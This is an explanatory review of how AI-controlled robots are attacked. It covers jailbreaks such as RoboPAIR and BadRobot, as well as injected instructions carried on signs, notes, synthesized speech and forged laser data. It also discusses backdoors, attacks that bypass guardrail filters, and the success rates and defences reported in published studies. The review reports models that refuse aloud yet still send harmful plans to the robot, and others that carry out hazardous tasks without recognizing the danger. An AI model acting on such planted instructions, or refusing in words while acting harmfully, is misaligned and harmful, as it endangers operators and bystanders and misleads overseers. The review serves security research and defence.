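# Turning AI-Controlled Robots Against Their Owners: Attacks, Evidence and Defences

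## How an AI-controlled robot gets its orders, and where they can be changed

For most of their history, robots could not take an order in words. An industrial arm repeated a path that an engineer had programmed. Later machines planned their own routes from maps and equations of motion, but somebody still had to translate the job into terms the software could use. During the 2020s, developers began to connect robots to large AI models that do this translation. The most common is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can turn a request into an answer or a plan. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, so it can read signs and describe scenes. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) count robots connected to such models as the third generation of robots in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on their security and privacy.

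A robot that acts on ordinary language can also act on words from the wrong source. A robot's operator is the person or organisation entitled to give it orders, often but not always its owner. An attacker wants the robot to do something the operator did not ask for, and can interfere at several points between the order and the motors.

### From a spoken order to a turning wheel

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a wheeled robot with an arm, "carry this box to the loading bay." A microphone picks up the sentence and a speech recogniser turns it into text. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Toyota home robot that works this way, which a Japanese student team prepared for the RoboCup@Home competition. The LLM receives this text with a description of the robot's role, information about its surroundings and a list of 12 skills,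 such as moving, finding an object and grasping. It then produces a task plan, which is an ordered list of actions for the robot to carry out. For a request to bring a cup from a desk, the LLM chooses moving, finding the cup and grasping it, in that order. For the box, the plan might be to go to the box, grasp it, go to the loading bay and put it down.

The LLM in such a design does not control the motors directly. In *ADM-Planner*, Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan (2026) built a mobile robot that collects containers and delivers them to recycling stations. The LLM can only choose from named skills, and a conventional program checks that each skill exists, that the object is on record and that the robot has room to carry it. A low-level controller then works out the path, avoids collisions and closes the gripper. The robot carries out one skill at a time, records the outcome, and calls the LLM again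 if a skill fails or if something the rest of the plan depends on has changed. In a small trial with six containers, the system called the LLM an average of six times per mission. Because these calls continue during the mission, an attacker who was not nearby when the worker spoke may still influence a later one.

Commercial systems have the same structure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) announced a Google planning model that takes in video, audio and text, plans the steps, and hands the movement to other software. In Google's demonstration, the model directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack in response to a spoken command. The software that handles movement may be the robot's own programming interface or a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which turns images and a text order directly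 into robot movements. A robot that runs on a VLA alone has fewer steps between order and movement, and there may be no written plan for anyone to inspect before it moves.

Gong and colleagues write the chain as three equations. The planner G takes the order u and everything observed so far, o, and produces a plan, p = G(u, o). A policy Π turns the observations and the plan into an action, a = Π(o, p). A controller K turns the action into motor commands c that suit the robot's current state x, c = K(a, x). The worker's sentence supplies only u. The observations feed both the planner and the policy, and the worker controls very few of them.

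### What else reaches the model

Before the worker speaks, the model already has its system instructions, which set out its role, its limits and whom to obey. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) prints the instructions for an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper. They describe the model as a casual and friendly arm, and require it to pass every request to a second model for planning and keep strictly to the plan that comes back. They also include safety rules, written as English sentences in the model's input, that require it to ask the user for confirmation, make one movement at a time and stop at any failure.

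The next input is the robot's memory. Each time Xiao and colleagues' robot queries its LLM, it sends five blocks of text: the goal; the robot's position, last result and anything it is holding; the rules and available skills; records of nearby objects; and a summary of finished work. Some of the object records come from a second robot flying overhead, so that robot's reports become part of the first robot's instructions.

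A robot's sensors can also add text to the LLM's input. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a set-up in which the perception software reads text in the scene and adds it to the observations sent to the LLM. *RIPA* (2026), a set of attacks on a simulated wheeled robot, covers three inputs: text from the camera, transcribed sound, and a description of what the laser scanner detects. The scanner description goes into the system instructions, which are supposed to carry the most authority.

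### Four places to interfere

Security researchers sort attackers by how much of the system they can reach. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) uses three levels. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and the robot's software, a grey-box attacker has access to only part of this, and a black-box attacker can only send the robot requests and watch what it does.

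A jailbreak is an order worded so that a model does what it was trained to refuse. It requires only black-box access and changes only u. The attacker must be able to speak or type to the robot, which is easy on some products. The Unitree Go2 robot dog in the 2024 experiments, for example, accepted only voice queries. In one respect, a robot is harder to jailbreak than a chatbot. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that the model must also produce a plan the machine can execute, and that older chatbot tricks often yielded plans with logical errors or calls to nonexistent functions.

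In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model was only meant to read, see or hear, such as a sign beside the loading bay. This changes o in the notation but leaves the worker's order intact. The attacker needs access to a place within the robot's view or earshot, or to a document or data feed that the robot consults. Gong and colleagues note that visibility, placement and viewing angle all limit such attacks. Forging scanner readings is a more demanding variant, because the attacker has to get onto the network that carries the robot's internal messages.

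A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It changes G or Π itself, so the order and the surroundings can be innocent apart from the trigger. The attacker generally needs to control some training data, the training process or the copy of the model that the robot's maker downloads. Gong and colleagues call this access restrictive, which is true for an outsider. But *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) quotes a statement from a member of the Binghamton University team behind one backdoor experiment, who warned that many robotics companies do not train their own LLMs. A maker that takes its model from a third party also depends on that party's security.

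An AI-controlled robot also relies on ordinary computers, networks and software. *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a robot dog with one onboard computer for perception, another for the motors and sensors, and a further computer that handles requests to the LLM. The system also includes a network cable, a Wi-Fi access point and a web page where the user types orders. Any of these parts may have a security flaw. Takeover means using such a flaw to gain control of the robot's computer, app or cloud account. Depending on where the flaw is, the attacker may need to be within radio range, on the same network, or only connected to the internet. An attacker who gets into the motor computer can send commands directly, bypassing the LLM, while one who gets into the cloud service can change what the LLM receives.

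Gong and colleagues found that research on the model and the robot's internal pipeline has grown faster than research on the networks, cloud services and software supply around them. The number of papers on each route is therefore a poor guide to which one an attacker would choose.

### One stream, and no dependable mark of who is speaking

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the system instructions, the worker's order, the memory records and the words on a sign as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers label each part as coming from the system, the user or an outside source, but the labels are also text in that sequence.

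In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an older attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command separately from the form's contents, so that the database cannot interpret the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it uses all its input the same way, to predict the next token. David C called the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges, and argued that the flaw may never be fully fixed.

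In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally separate text according to the label that marks its source. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which of five labels a passage carried. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only from the labels. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as its reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, which shows that style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make software agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

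Those agents read web pages and had no bodies. Ordinary injections also mostly failed against them, succeeding 0–2% of the time against every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Training evidently helps against familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models learning to recognise the attacks rather than the speaker, which would leave them open to unfamiliar attacks. An LLM in a robot takes in signs and transcripts in the same way, so it should have the same weakness, but experiments on robots are needed to measure how often this leads to movement.

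### Why a refusal may not stop the arm

A chatbot that refuses a request takes no further action, but a robot's model may produce both words for the person and a plan for the controller. The controller receives only the plan and moves the arm accordingly. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier study, BadRobot, identified a weakness here, because a model can refuse aloud and still generate the harmful plan. A checking program like Xiao and colleagues' might not stop that plan, since it tests whether a plan is well formed and feasible, and a harmful plan can be both.

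Models that refuse a hazardous request in chat often carry it out when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models five hazardous jobs, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and varied only the way the model responded. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked in text for instructions, but 18–25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the form of control. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they set gripper positions, and three refused in 41% of 252 trials in which they set joint angles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

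Sun and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Some decisions depended on doubt about what an object was. More often, the model misidentified the object and never recognised a hazard. Sometimes it identified the object correctly but did not work out the consequences. In 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner task, no transcript mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite those dangers in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified a doll and stabbed it anyway. Each task was worded only one way and the groups of trials were small, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But these limits do not easily explain such a large drop, and an attacker would start from that lower level, since the researchers used little or no trickery to reach it.

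VLAs may be even less able to refuse orders. *HazardArena* (2026) observes that their training mainly teaches them to predict actions or imitate movements, and it is unclear whether their knowledge of the world restrains their actions. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that several models that had learned not to start a prohibited task would still finish one already under way. Even when a robot does stop, it can either drop the object or keep holding it, with different physical results.

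### Hijack, malfunction and misuse

If the robot drives the box into a colleague's legs, the movement alone does not reveal the cause. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, separates cases by who intended harm. In a hijack, an attacker intends the harm and makes the system act against its operator's wishes. In misuse, the user or operator intends it. In a malfunction, nobody intends harm, but the system makes an error.

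A malfunction is easy to mistake for an attack, because a plan can make sense in words and still be dangerous. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that language leaves out force, friction and timing, and that an action that is safe in one position can injure someone in another. Hijack and misuse can also look identical, since the same jailbreak is misuse when the operator types it and a hijack when a stranger does. Hoffmann accepts that the categories overlap and notes that people often attack AI systems in order to misuse them. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what reached the model and who sent it. If a takeover bypassed the model, even this record may show nothing unusual.

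### What the evidence can establish

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. RIPA, for example, counts a run as a success when the robot heads for the attacker's chosen zone instead of the operator's. It reports 100 runs for each basic form of the attack on each model.

Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the rate depends on how successes are counted. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of being counted as successful if researchers allow 392 tries and require only one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Errors in judging results distort the rates further. In one of their examples, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, but a judge that is right 80% of the time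 on both scores them at 60% and 46%. Robot studies must also choose whether to measure success in the model's written answer, the plan or the robot's movement. *When Prompts Control Robots* placed hostile text directly into the robot's observations, without a camera having to read it, and therefore presents its rates as an upper bound.

A laboratory experiment can show that an attack works on a given model under given conditions, and roughly how often, but not that anyone uses it. A public demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how reliable it is. A disclosed flaw, often with a public identifier called a CVE number, shows that outsiders could have got into particular products, whether or not any did. Recorded incidents are the only direct evidence of harm, and they are patchy. The AI Incident Database, Hoffmann's source, depends on what journalists choose to cover, and most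 of the attacks in it took place in experiments. Trials of defences measure protection against the attacks that the testers thought to try, so they can make a defence look stronger than it is. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers routinely broke models with near-perfect safety scores.

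## Experiments in which the attacker gives the robot its orders

Two teams published the first jailbreaks of LLM-controlled robots in 2024, about three months apart. In both teams' experiments, the attacker took the operator's place and spoke or typed to the robot. One team, from the University of Pennsylvania, built a program called RoboPAIR that succeeded in every trial the team reported.

### RoboPAIR and its 100%

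*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* describes tests of RoboPAIR on three systems. The first was Dolphins, an Nvidia model for self-driving cars. The researchers showed it seven short traffic videos and tried to get it to produce plans that would, for example, drive the car into pedestrians or off a bridge. The second was the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The third was Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog whose voice assistant apparently ran on the older GPT-3.5. The researchers tried to make both the Jackal and the Go2 carry out the same seven tasks: finding the most harmful place for a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, looking for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and colliding with someone.

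The researchers tried each method 35 times on each system, five times per task. Plain harmful orders worked five times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and three times on the Go2, while RoboPAIR's orders worked every time on all three. The program accounts for only part of this success, because two simple methods that the researchers wrote by hand worked between 30 and 35 times on each system. The team concluded that LLM-controlled robots, unlike chatbots, were "fundamentally unaligned", because even thinly disguised orders got past their refusals.

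Success meant something different on each system. Dolphins produced only text, and no car moved. The Go2 had to move physically, but there was no bomb, and the dog used only movements it would make for any owner. The Go2's model could also call the function that switches off obstacle avoidance. When the researchers got the model to call it, the dog walked into whatever was in its path, which is worrying whatever the task.

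The three tests also assumed different levels of access. Nvidia publishes Dolphins, so the attacker could have the whole model. On the Jackal, the attacker knew the design and the system instructions but could not bypass the control software. The researchers class the Go2 as a black box, but they had already obtained its system instructions, which a passer-by would not have, and used them to prepare their orders on OpenAI's models.

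Before publishing, the team shared its findings with the three manufacturers and thanked them for the discussions that followed. None of the three replied to Choi's inquiries for *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Members of the team later built RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a robot's plans.

### Three ways for a model to fail

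The other 2024 experiment explains more about what goes wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, score a robot's words and its actions separately, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and call the robot jailbroken if the product of the two is 0. They describe three failures:

- The attacker talks the model out of its limits, and both its words and its actions become unsafe (0 × 0).
- The model refuses in words but still sends the harmful action to the controller (1 × 0).
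- The model does not foresee that a movement will hurt someone, so it agrees politely and carries it out (also 1 × 0).

Anyone who monitored only the robot's speech would catch the first failure and miss the other two.

The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests, covering physical harm, privacy violations, fraud, sabotage and other categories, and tried to cause each failure in several models. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful action on three OpenAI models, from oldest to newest. These tests did not use a physical robot.

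| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful order | 39% | 25% | 24% |
| Talked out of its limits | 88% | 83% | 45% |
| Refuses but acts | 75% | 66% | 54% |
| Does not foresee the harm | 79% | 65% | 49% |

Five kinds of jailbreak that people had already shared for use on chatbots worked 1–14% of the time, compared with 25% for plain orders. They did worse because a model that complied with the jailbreak tended to respond as if it weren't controlling a robot.

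Zhang and colleagues then connected GPT-4-turbo to two physical robot arms and gave the orders by voice. With 35 requests for each attack, the arms carried out the harmful action 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for plain orders. The 69% rate is slightly below the computer-only results, but it shows that the failures can still occur despite speech recognition, camera errors and the mechanics of a real arm.

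### Models that turn orders directly into movement

A VLA may not refuse dangerous orders, so an attacker who can give it orders may not need to trick it. *HazardArena* tested this with pairs of tasks that need the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The researchers trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at these tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot arm.

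Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial attacks on robotic vision language action models*, asked how much control an attacker could gain through text alone. Some VLAs, including the widely used OpenVLA, produce movements as tokens, much as an LLM produces words. Methods that force a chatbot to output a chosen word can therefore force such a model to output a chosen movement. For any movement the model could output, the researchers could find text that produced it, and the text did not have to be related to harm. Text given once at the start often kept its effect as the camera's view changed.

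An attacker who can trigger any individual movement may still be unable to make a robot do a job. To move a bowl, an arm has to approach it, grip it, lift it, carry it and let go, and each step changes what the camera sees next. In the earlier notation, a VLA working alone computes aₖ = Π(oₖ, u) at each step k, and the action aₖ helps determine the next observation oₖ₊₁. The order u stays the same throughout, so a corrupted order influences every step, including the model's response to situations that its earlier movements created.

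Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, showed that an attacker can control the final result by altering the robot's orders. The altered orders still read like the operator's own and never mentioned what the attacker wanted. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed the original job and completed the attacker's instead. In simulation, success rates ranged from 82.8% to 97.5% across nine VLAs and exceeded 90% on seven of them. The researchers also report that altered orders redirected a small physical arm.

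The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers left out scenes where the robot could not do both jobs when asked plainly, and they could try candidate orders on the same model in the same scene before choosing one. They accept that this may overstate what an attacker could do against a locked-down product. An attacker who controls the whole order could also ask for the other job openly, which worked in most scenes. The disguise is useful mainly when an operator reads the order before the robot runs it, for example in a saved list of tasks. It also depends on details of written text that would probably be lost if the order were read aloud.

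### Whether the rates have fallen since 2024

The table above contains the best like-for-like evidence of improvement. On the same requests, all three attacks worked less often on each newer OpenAI model, and the success rate for talking the model out of its limits almost halved between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. But that comparison stops in 2024. The RoboPAIR results show no such improvement, as the attack succeeded in all 35 trials whether the researchers prepared its orders for the Go2 on GPT-3.5 or on GPT-4.

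In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues reran both sets of attacks on a simulated household robot, using 300 dangerous tasks involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Without a guardrail, RoboPAIR produced the harmful result 50% of the time, and the three BadRobot attacks did so 32%, 48% and 55% of the time.

The 50% result is not directly comparable with the earlier 100%, because the harm had to happen in the simulator, where a robot can fail through clumsiness. This robot completed only 65% of harmless tasks when nobody was attacking it. Its planner was also GPT-4o, as in the 2024 Jackal. Wang and colleagues repeated the work on a newer open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and found largely similar trends, which is some evidence against a large improvement.

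Sun and colleagues tested current models with hardly any trickery, so their experiment does not retest jailbreaks. Only one of their five tasks, stabbing a doll, was openly violent. On the physical robot, the models refused it in 70 of 118 trials, and two of the six models never refused it. In 2024, only 4 of 70 plain harmful orders worked on the Jackal and the Go2. A difference in the orders may explain why the newer models look worse. The 2024 orders generally stated the harm, whereas the doll order did not name its target, so the model had to work it out from the camera. Sun and colleagues add that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, so refusals could be even rarer in ordinary use.

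The opinion article *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that a range of AI-controlled robots rejected openly malicious commands but obeyed reworded ones. It gives no rates and does not name the models, so it cannot show a trend.

None of these studies repeats the 2024 attacks on the same robots with current models, so it remains unknown whether a robot on sale today is harder to jailbreak than the 2024 Go2. Jailbreaks still worked on robot planners in 2026, often around half the time in simulation, and the attacks on VLAs worked more often.

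### Why 35 out of 35 is not a rate for all robots

If an attack works with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For a run of 35 successes to have at least a 5% chance, p must be about 92% or higher, which sounds like strong evidence.

But RoboPAIR's 35 trials on each system were five repeats of seven tasks, and a model that fails once on a task will probably fail on it again. If we treat the seven tasks as the sample, the same calculation gives 65%. If we want to estimate how many kinds of robot are vulnerable, the sample is three systems, and the figure drops to 37%. Both figures also assume that the tasks and robots were chosen at random, which they were not.

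The researchers had good reason to choose tasks separately for each robot, since robots differ in the kinds of harm they can do, as Robey explains in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*. The Go2 could complete all seven of its tasks by combining movements it already had. Such a list is suitable for testing whether refusals hold, but it leaves out everything the robot is too limited to do. Estimating an attack success rate for the field would require a sample of robots in actual use, running their current software, and tasks weighted by what attackers are likely to want.

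### Who can give a robot an order

In all these experiments, the attacker can already give the robot orders or change the text of one. This is the main objection to treating them as evidence of hijacking. The Pennsylvania team accepts that its attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 require physical access, which it considers a significant barrier. Zhang and colleagues say the same of their attacks, and add that the robot would need to lack basic safety monitoring and have something dangerous within reach.

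The researchers spoke their orders to the Go2 through Unitree's phone app, so a stranger shouting at the robot dog in the street would not have repeated the experiment. The stranger would presumably have needed a phone with access to that dog. A thief who takes a robot without the owner's phone or account has the same problem, unless the robot obeys any voice. Once the thief has taken the robot away, making it misbehave does little further harm to the owner. A burglar who finds a voice-controlled robot running in the house is a more serious case.

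The objection is much weaker where the public is supposed to talk to the robot. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, assume a mall, factory or other shared space where anyone can give commands. In their test on a physical arm, with a toy standing in for a person, 18 of 20 harmful orders got past the checks and the arm carried out 12.

Homes lie in between, because guests, cleaners and delivery workers may come within earshot. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, tests whether a robot treats such people differently from residents. For instance, the robot should not give a delivery worker a tour of the house, information about the residents or any of their belongings. To follow these rules, a robot has to know who is speaking. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice-controlled AI, points out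 that filters which pick out speech meant for the device do not identify the speaker or establish whether that person may give the order. Separate methods can make it harder to pass off a recorded or cloned voice as the owner's.

An attacker may not need to jailbreak a robot that does not check who is giving it orders. A resident might ask it to unlock a door or carry a laptop to the hall, and a burglar could use the same requests to steal. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much here, because the request itself is harmless. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a test of voice commands in cars, therefore gives the model information about the speaker and the state of the vehicle as well as the words of the command. When asked to unlock the doors, the car may be right to agree if it is parked, refuse at motorway speed, and ask for confirmation if it has not verified the speaker.

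The attacker also does not have to be nearby if the robot takes orders online. *AgentRob* (2026) describes a prototype that receives commands through posts on an internet forum and checks only whether a post is addressed to the robot. For real use, the paper recommends letting only accounts with a robot-operator role post commands. The robot's security would then depend partly on the security of those accounts.

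## Experiments in which signs, sounds or sensor data carry the attacker's orders

An attacker who cannot give a robot orders directly may still be able to write them on a sign in view of its camera. Researchers have tested such prompt injections with printed notes, synthetic speech and false obstacle readings, mostly in simulators or on photographs.

### How an observation becomes part of the task

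A model that receives a sign's words, a transcript or a sensor report alongside the operator's order has to work out which to follow. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested how well a model does this. Their simulated robot had to put food in a fridge, while the attacker's text, placed either in the order or in the robot's observations, told it to break two objects. When the text was a bare instruction, the robot completed half of the attacker's actions if the text was in the order but only a fifth if it was in the observations, so the model did distinguish the two to some extent. The difference almost vanished when the text was disguised as an official message, a notice about the kitchen or a formatted robot command. The robot then completed 50–60% of the actions with the text in the order and 50–70% with it in the observations. Each figure comes from only five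 runs, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

Longer jobs were harder for the attacker. When the job needed four interdependent actions, text in the observations got the robot to carry out 15% of them on average, compared with 63% for the two-action job. The researchers attribute this to another part of the software, which kept listing the operator's subtasks, so the robot tended to return to them.

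The team also ran two robots together and put the attacker's text only in the first robot's observations. In all five runs, the second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions. In three of them, the robots also finished putting the food away, so a monitor that checked only the operator's task would have missed the attack. The text affected the second robot because the model chose both robots' actions in response to a single request. Using a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

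When the text was in the second robot's observations instead, the first robot never acted on it. The researchers suggest that the model chose the first robot's action before reading the text. This is doubtful, because a language model reads its whole input before it starts writing its answer.

### Signs in front of cars and drones

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested signs against driving and drone software. They assumed that an attacker could place a sign in the camera's view, knew the robot's task and system instructions, and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. An automated search chose the signs' words and colours using one set of images, and the researchers measured success on a different set.

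They tested three tasks:

- **Driving.** DriveLM, a research system, answers questions about six camera views of a street and then chooses an action. The sign tried to make it choose a dangerous one, such as driving on while people were crossing. The images were real driving photographs.
- **Finding a car.** CloudTrack helps a drone search for a described object. The sign tried to pass off an ordinary car as a police car.
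- **Emergency landing.** A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign was on the crowded roof. These images and the CloudTrack ones came from a simulator.

The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
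| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

InternVL, an open model small enough to run on a robot's own hardware, chose the dangerous driving action a third of the time even without an attacker's sign. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Signs had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to its better reading of text.

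In a further simulation, the drone flew the landing approach instead of judging single images. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

The hardware test used a small robot car in a university corridor. A second car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to continue 4% of the time with no sign, 88% with a printed sign on the second car, and 92.5% with the sign beside the route. InternVL's rates for the same three conditions were 17%, 54% and 42%. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs taken with the signs and cars in different positions and lighting, so they appear to count dangerous commands, not collisions.

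The signs seem to work because the model interprets their meaning. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe. The same team also tried an older kind of attack, a printed pattern with no readable words, on a different model. The pattern worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and only 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

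UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives a top success rate of 95.5%, for the car search. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but its results tables list 92% and 92.5% for that task on the original images.

### Notes on a robot arm's table

An automated search produced the *CHAI* signs. For *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 notes themselves, which gives a better idea of what a less determined attacker could do. They photographed a robot arm's workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and one printed note. They gave each model a photograph and an order that required it to put a fruit in the blue basket. The models returned plans, but the arm did not move.

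In 1,800 trials per model, the notes produced the attacker's intended result 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note in the same place never produced that result.

Success rates varied widely between the notes. Five were ordinary workplace labels, and they never worked. Five others were written as if they came from the control system, the operator or a safety rule, and they worked 57–80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the order. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of notes. Without the five labels, GPT-4o's rate would have been 36%.

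GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the order given to the robot spelled out the whole sorting rule. Attacks then succeeded 32% of the time against GPT-4o and 41% against Gemini, compared with 19% and 21% for the simplest order. Notes that tried to change the sorting rule worked only when the order had stated one.

The researchers also checked whether each model mentioned the note in its written reasoning. It did so in 99.9% of successful attacks, so they could separate each success rate into two parts:

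attack success rate ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, for Gemini 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen mentioned the notes less often than the others, but the larger difference is that it usually disregarded those it did mention. The split is only approximate because a model can read a note without mentioning it. The models also had to give their choice before their reasoning, so the reasoning may be a justification and not the cause of the choice. The reasoning would still give an investigator something to look for in the robot's records.

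Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate request cut it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. Covering all text in the photograph before the model saw it stopped every attack on all three models.

Covering text worked without loss here because the task required no reading. A robot that fetches medicine or finds a warehouse shelf has to read labels, and a car has to read road signs. In slides for their 2026 talk on *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues add that some legitimate signs are temporary, such as the handheld signs road workers use to direct traffic, which makes it hard to give a robot a list of signs to trust. The model has to read these signs and decide whether the instruction is appropriate, and the attacks exploit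 that judgement.

### Text, speech and obstacle data on one robot

The experiments described so far used only text that a robot could see. In *RIPA*, published in June 2026, Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University also used sound and obstacle data to mislead a simulated robot. In the text and speech tests, the attacker tried to make the robot drive to the wrong zone.

Dorzhiev first compared five models using three attack texts. The first openly told the model to disregard its order, while the second and third imitated the formatting that software uses for privileged instructions.

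| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Open countermand | Imitation 1 | Imitation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always resisted the open countermand. Those two still obeyed both imitations, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that models learn to recognise familiar attacks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in their makers and training.

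Like RoboPAIR's repeated trials, the 100 runs behind each figure provide less evidence than 100 independent tests would, because they repeated the same text with the model's randomness set as low as possible. In 15 of DeepSeek's 100 runs, the hosting service answered too late, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. Excluding them corrects DeepSeek's attack success rate from 61% to 72% (61 of 85).

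For the camera tests, Dorzhiev created five small images of text, and the robot's software read all of them, including a blurred one, correctly apart from trivial differences. Because the images were computer-made, the tests do not show how well a camera would read a sign across a room.

In the sound tests, one program read the three attack texts aloud and another transcribed them. DeepSeek followed the transcribed orders in 89 of 90 runs, and the one failure was another late answer. One transcript had a word error rate of 92%, but the model still identified the intended destination.

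The obstacle tests assumed an attacker who was already on the robot's internal network and could forge laser readings. In all 90 runs, DeepSeek turned or stopped the robot as the attacker wanted. In 30 of those runs, the false data showed the way ahead as clear and every other direction as blocked, but the robot stopped anyway.

Dorzhiev notes that an attacker with this access could also send commands straight to the wheels. False readings are harder to detect, though, because the robot's records would show it responding sensibly to an obstacle. The model had no other information to check the readings against, so a 100% success rate is to be expected.

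### What the filter results can support

*RIPA* also tests a guardrail, a two-stage filter for text and speech. Fixed rules first check for suspicious words and patterns, and either block a flagged message or pass it to a second language model for a decision. The filter stopped all the known attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands. It did not cover the obstacle data.

Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each wording 30 times. In 58 of the 570 attempts, or 10.2%, the attack got past the filter and redirected the robot. Three more wordings got past the filter, but the robot's model did not follow them. The first stage classified every successful attack as clean, so none reached the second model.

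A 10.2% rate may sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − (1 − 0.102)¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

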